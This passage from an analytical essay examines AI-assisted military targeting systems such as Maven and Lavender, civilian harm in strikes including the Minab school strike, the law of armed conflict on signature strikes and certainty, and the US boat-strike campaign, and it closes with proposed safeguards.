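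Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so a higher death toll per strike accounts for the other 19 or so. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from roughly 9 of 64 to 31 or more of 153, a change that could be due to chance.

The rules for strikes also changed. In March 2017 President Donald Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". This removed the requirement of near certainty that strikes would not harm civilians, The Intercept (2020) reported. According to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*, the military could now kill anyone it judged to be a member of the armed group al-Shabaab, whereas under President Obama a suspect generally also had to threaten the United States. Lower-ranking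 commanders could now approve strikes, and the military relied more on contractors. The looser rules came nine months before Maven, so they also cover part of the "before" period, which makes the effects of the two changes even harder to separate. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm, but the figures don't show that it increased harm either.

A more direct comparison would need a record of which strikes used AI, and the US military may not have one. In February 2024 it attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said machine learning had helped identify them. The military later accepted that it had unintentionally killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A spokesperson first told Airwars there was no indication that anyone had used AI to choose the target, then said the command had "no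 way of knowing" whether the strike was one of those Moore had described.

### The school in Minab

The strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, was a different kind of failure. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. In September, Bloomberg reported on an internal Pentagon review that remains unpublished. According to Erfan's summary, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), investigators blamed outdated intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. *В США выявили цепочку ошибок, приведших к удару по школе в Иране* (Vedomosti, 2026) also lists old intelligence, late image updates and excessive trust in AI.

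EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg as reporting that Maven had recommended the site, but adds that AI's role was still unresolved in October. The military was relying on stale information about a building and had not mistaken the children's behaviour for that of fighters. Up-to-date images might have prevented the attack. InoSMI's *Обо всем знали* (2026), a Russian translation of an American press report, says an analyst's earlier warning about the data went unheeded. Acting on that warning might also have prevented the attack.

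### Can these tools make targeting more accurate?

There is a reasonable case that AI systems can help protect civilians. Software can watch more video than any crew, and a program that detects a vehicle people missed could also detect a child. It can quickly compare sources and reveal conflicts between them. It does not get tired or want revenge. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

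The closest thing to a measurement in the officers' accounts is the hand-checked sample of Lavender's choices, in which 90% were correct. That would be a good result for a first list of leads, but the officers gave no comparable figure for human analysts working without Lavender. The software would be an improvement on analysts who were right 80% of the time, but would make five times as many errors as analysts who were right 98% of the time. According to Manson, Maven's first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain and difficult conditions, and at times less than 10%.

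Faster analysis could also protect civilians indirectly if officers spent the time saved on checking each target, but in the Gaza accounts they spent it on more targets. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that Israel appeared to use AI more for speed than accuracy, but cautions that outsiders cannot fully test the claims without access to the systems.

American officials have also emphasised speed, which Moore described after the 2024 strikes as "the benefit that you get from algorithms". *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Maven's help. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that militaries were using such systems mainly to generate as many potentially valuable targets as possible. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who directed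 the agency that runs Maven, said that a team of 20 using it had outperformed the 2,000-strong targeting cell behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Faster targeting is not necessarily more accurate, and if the error rate stays the same, a team that produces targets a hundred times faster per person also makes mistakes a hundred times faster per person.

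## When does the law allow an attack on someone known only by a pattern or a score?

Under the law of armed conflict, whether a person may be attacked depends on their status or conduct. The attacker does not have to know the person's name. Soldiers in battle rarely know whom they are shooting at, and a signature strike on an unidentified fighter can be lawful. Knowing who someone is does not by itself make an attack lawful either. In the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, the legal researcher Emelie Andersin points out that facial recognition can match a face to an identity but cannot establish whether the person is a civilian.

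### Who may be attacked

The basic rule, distinction, allows attacks only on fighters and military objectives, never on civilians. Under Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, attackers who doubt whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one, and must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) explains that "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, considering both humanitarian and military factors. The United States and Israel have not ratified the protocol, but both accept distinction as customary law, which binds every state.

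In a war between a state and an armed group, people lose their protection from attack in two main ways. One is by belonging to the group. The state may attack members at any time, even when they are asleep, unless they have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. In 2009, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, issued guidance that proposed counting as members only people with a "continuous combat function", meaning a lasting role in fighting or in planning or commanding it. Under this definition, a full-time recruiter or fundraiser remains a civilian. The United States takes a broader view of membership.

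Membership can make someone a lawful target in only one part of an organisation. Just Security's *Operation Southern Spear*, a legal analysis from December 2025, treats Hamas's armed wing, but not Hamas as a whole, as a group whose members Israel could target.

The other way is direct participation in hostilities. A civilian who participates directly loses protection from attack for as long as the participation lasts. According to Just Security, the experts who advised the ICRC all agreed that a civilian driving ammunition to a firing position at the front is participating directly, but one driving it from a factory to a port is not, because too many steps separate that trip from the fighting. An attacker may still destroy the truck going to the port, but must count the driver's probable death as civilian harm and weigh it against the military advantage.

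The rule of proportionality makes mistakes about who is a fighter more dangerous. It forbids attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm, but it does not count harm to fighters. If analysts wrongly classify a man as a fighter, he becomes a target and is also left out of the estimate of civilian deaths.

### Which signatures are good enough?

In *'One Hell of a Killing Machine'* (2013), the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller applied these rules to the American drone campaign. He concluded that some signature strikes clearly respect distinction, while others violate it or need evidence that the United States was unlikely to have. In a lecture summarised by the UCLA International Institute (2013), he asked whether each signature is legally sufficient to make the person a target, and whether there is enough evidence that the person was doing what it describes; a strike is lawful only if both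 are true.

| Signature | Heller's view | Limits and innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Transporting weapons | Adequate | Merely being armed is not enough, since nearly all men in Yemen are |
| Being in a known al-Qaeda compound | Adequate | A mainly civilian compound is a target only during military use |
| Being a man of military age in an area of terrorist activity | Inadequate | Ordinary residents fit it |
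| Consorting with known militants | Inadequate | Relatives, traders and journalists fit it |
| Travelling in trucks with other armed men where al-Qaeda is in control | Inadequate | Armed civilians fit it |
| "Facilitating" terrorism | Depends on interpretation | Guiding an armed group or supplying ammunition during fighting counts; recruitment, propaganda, financing and lodging do not |

The loosest signatures that officials described for Pakistan are therefore unlawful on Heller's analysis. His approval of the weapons signature needs some qualification because, as in the ammunition example, a hired driver moving rifles far from any fighting may still be a civilian, even if the rifles are a lawful target.

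Heller also doubted that the United States had enough evidence for many of its strikes. To confirm that someone belongs to an armed group, analysts usually have to follow the person over time, using intercepts and informants. But most signature strikes hit low- and mid-level militants, who seldom merit that much effort. The most controversial ones took place in parts of Pakistan and Yemen where intercepts and informants were scarce.

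### A travel pattern and a score

Phone data reverses the usual difficulty, because the evidence of the behaviour is excellent but the behaviour itself proves little. When a phone matches the NSA's pattern for an al-Qaeda courier, the network has recorded the journeys and the changes of SIM card, although not who was carrying the phone. The problem is Heller's first question, since travelling between Peshawar and Lahore is not an act of war and the pattern matters only as a clue that the user is a courier. If Pakistan had 1,000 couriers, only one in ten of the phones flagged by even the NSA's better model would have been a courier's. No reasonable reading of the law allows an attack with that much doubt.

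Being a courier may not be enough to make someone a lawful target either. A courier who regularly carries attack orders to fighters probably has a combat function, because the orders are part of the operation. But delivering bin Laden's recordings to a television station is distributing propaganda, which Heller does not consider grounds for attack. The evidence would have to show what the courier carries and for whom, and phone records don't contain that information.

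An officer learns even less from a high score produced by a system like Lavender than from a travel pattern, which at least describes something a person did. A score of, say, 85 combines many such facts into one number, and an officer who sees only the number cannot tell whether it reflects contact with a commander or being in a large chat group. An attack based on membership in an armed group would be justified only if the file behind the score showed that the person had a combat role in Hamas's armed wing or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. A civil defence worker has no such role, even if his phone records closely resemble a fighter's.

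Andersin argues that Lavender's reported indicators, such as nicknames and devices once linked to militants, are far from definitive. She also argues that the 20-second check officers described could never satisfy the rule of distinction, which requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians. Her conclusion relies on accounts that the Israeli military disputes. If those accounts are accurate, she is right, because confirming that a target is male does not help show that he is a fighter.

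### How certain must an attacker be?

Heller observed that there is no international standard of certainty for attacking unknown people. Courts and governments have described the test differently. In 2003 the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, ruling on the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, said soldiers must not attack someone unless it is reasonable to believe that the person is a combatant. In 2006 Israel's Supreme Court set a stricter test, requiring thoroughly verified information before a targeted killing. When Britain ratified Additional Protocol I, it declared that the presumption of civilian status applies only when "substantial doubt" remains. The US Defense Department used to deny, in its manual on the law of war, that customary law contained such a presumption. In 2023 it revised the manual to tell commanders to presume that people are protected unless the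 available information indicates otherwise.

None of these tests states the required certainty as a percentage. The ICRC's 2009 guidance ties the standard to the certainty an attacker can reasonably achieve in the circumstances, so a soldier under fire may act on weaker evidence than a planner who has had a drone over a house for hours.

Lavender's reported 90% precision is an average, so even if there were an agreed percentage for the certainty the law requires, it would not show whether a particular attack met it. People near the cut-off score are presumably less likely to be fighters than people at the top of the list. If 30,000 of the 37,000 people on the list each had a 95% chance of being fighters and the other 7,000 each had a 69% chance, the average would still be 90%. If the law required 80% certainty, attacking any of those 7,000 people would be unlawful, and about 2,200 of them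 would not be fighters.

The duty to verify applies at any level of certainty, so a commander who is 90% sure must still make a further check, such as reading the file, if it is feasible. Human Rights Watch argues that a military cannot use time pressure to excuse skipped checks if it created that pressure by choosing a faster method. This reading of "feasible" is persuasive because a military could otherwise reduce its legal duties by buying faster software. It still allows quick decisions when the enemy creates the pressure, for example when a crew has only minutes to stop a rocket launch.

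### Who makes the judgement?

The ICRC accepts that commanders may use software to help them decide, but insists that a person must make the legal judgement. Its April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* says that the people using a system are the ones who must comply with the law. Someone who attacks solely because of the system's output is acting as a "human rubber stamp". The law requires that person to consider all reasonably available information, of which the output is only part.

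Supporters of these tools reply that more data helps attackers take precautions. This argument has legal force because an attacker who can find out more has a duty to check more. If an officer could easily consult a system showing that a family had moved into a building, ignoring it might be unlawful. The ICRC partly agrees, saying that careful use of AI may reduce harm to civilians. It suggests tools that track where civilians are or recognise the emblems of protected sites.

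The argument is most convincing for tools that search for reasons to hold fire, because their false alarms may let a fighter escape, while a false alarm from a tool that nominates targets may lead to a civilian's death. More data helps only if it adds new information, which further phone records might not do for a journalist like Zaidan. The ICRC also warns that training data can quickly become outdated once a war begins, because the parties change how they operate.

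### The boat strikes

Since September 2025 the United States has carried out lethal strikes on suspected drug smugglers at sea. CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026) puts the death toll at 248 or more after a strike on 5 December 2026. According to Inquisitr's *US military strike kills 2 aboard alleged drug boat in Caribbean* (2026), the military said that the boat hit that day was on an established trafficking route and that "confirmed intelligence" showed it was involved in trafficking, but offered no evidence.

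Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the still-secret order for the campaign in August 2025. *Killing Spree* (Isacson and Walsh, 2026), a report for WOLA, an advocacy group that opposes the strikes, cites The Washington Post's account of the order. According to that account, the order requires "reasonable certainty" that the adult males on board are members of, or affiliated with, a "designated terrorist organization", meaning one of 24 groups on a secret list. It does not require the military to identify anyone on board. The report contrasts this with the "near certainty" that the Obama administration required for drone strikes. But that standard was a policy, which the administration described as stricter than the law, so a lower standard is not automatically unlawful.

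The word "affiliated" is a bigger legal problem than "reasonable", because an attacker can be completely certain of an affiliation that does not make someone a lawful target. Representative Sara Jacobs, a Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said officials told her that an affiliate could be "as much as three hops away" from a group. If everyone had 50 contacts and none overlapped, more than 100,000 people would be within three hops of a single member. Counting only those on suspicious boats narrows the group considerably, but it would still include passengers and hired hands.

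Officials later described one of the 11 people killed in the first strike as a member of a listed group and the other ten as affiliates. The Intercept's *Top Pentagon Official Admits Boat Strike May Have Killed Victims* (2026) reports that when a senior officer was asked whether some of them might have been victims of human trafficking, he or she replied, "They could be." In June 2026 two senators said that the targeting criteria did not include having drugs or weapons on board.

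Coast Guard records give a rough idea of how often suspicions about boats are wrong. Over 13 months in 2024 and 2025, about one in five boats the Coast Guard stopped on suspicion of smuggling had no contraband on board. At that rate, around 13 of the 67 boats the military had struck by mid-July 2026 would have carried none. The true number could be lower, because the military may choose its targets more carefully than the Coast Guard and some crews may throw their cargo overboard before a search.

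Isacson and Walsh also report that the military had recovered three survivors by then and that none of them faced charges. Representative Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, told Pentagon briefers that they apparently needed "less evidence to kill somebody than you do to hold them".

The campaign uses signals intelligence, though no phone-data classifier is publicly known to be involved. Admiral Frank Bradley, who commanded the first strike, confirmed to senators that the NSA was significantly involved. He also said the strikes built on "the last 25 years of persona targeting", meaning strikes on people. Intercepted communications are reportedly one factor in deciding who counts as an affiliate.

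US Southern Command, which oversees military operations in the region, told The Intercept that the strikes were "deliberate, lawful, and precise" and did not target civilians. The administration makes its legal case in a classified Justice Department opinion. According to The Intercept's *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly*, the opinion claims that the United States is in an armed conflict with drug cartels and that their cargoes are military targets because they earn the cartels money.

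Just Security rejects the claim that there is an armed conflict. An armed conflict requires intense fighting with a group organised to carry out military operations, and drug smuggling involves neither. Without one, human rights law applies, and a state may kill intentionally only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect life from an imminent threat. Membership of a group does not meet that test, so the strikes would be unlawful even if every target were correctly identified as a member. According to Just Security, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the military could have intercepted the first boat but destroyed it to "send a message". That makes it very difficult to argue that the killings were unavoidable.

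The Just Security analysis adds that the crews would not be lawful targets even in an armed conflict. Someone taking drugs to distant buyers is further removed from combat than the driver taking ammunition to a port, and the Pentagon regarded the drivers of Islamic State's oil trucks as civilians. The arguments that have become public do not answer this objection, though the full Justice Department opinion may contain better ones.

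Heller had raised a related problem with drone strikes outside war zones. A state's right of self-defence may justify using force on another state's territory, but killing a particular person there needs its own justification. Heller concluded that most signature strikes allowed by the law of war would violate human rights law.

### Proposed safeguards

Most safeguards proposed in 2025 and 2026 concern AI in war, so they would not resolve the objection to the boat strikes. But they would help check the three inferences behind a strike on an unknown phone user, which are about the user's behaviour, who has the phone and where the phone is.

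Human Rights Watch wants an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until states agree on rules. This would stop militaries from relying on software to infer from behaviour that someone is a fighter. It would do less to prevent errors in the other two inferences, because analysts can follow a phone to the wrong person or house without AI. Human Rights Watch also wants limits on speed and scale, so that users can properly consider each decision. Andersin's article for the Lieber Institute similarly suggests slowing decisions down and restricting these tools where civilians are present. Officers could then check all three inferences, provided they did not use the extra time to process more targets.

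The ICRC would let militaries keep using decision-support systems under stricter conditions. It recommends reliable data that represent the place where the military will use the system, including how civilians there behave and move. Such data would test inferences drawn from a person's behaviour. Developers working on Gaza, for example, would have to account for displaced families who change phones and addresses. The ICRC also wants users to be able to see how current the data are and to challenge the result. An officer could then notice that a phone's last recorded location was six hours old.

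Developers could measure errors in all three inferences by testing the tools before use. They would need to test connected tools together because, as the ICRC warns, a mistake in one system can compound through the next. The ICRC also recommends reviews after attacks. If investigators established who had died and who had been carrying the phone, they could tell whether errors were becoming more common.

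Confirming who has a phone usually requires evidence from outside the phone network. The request to kill Qari Munib included such a check, a recent sighting by someone who could recognise him. A similar check could work for a target whose name is unknown, if a witness could link the person carrying the phone to the conduct that made him a lawful target.
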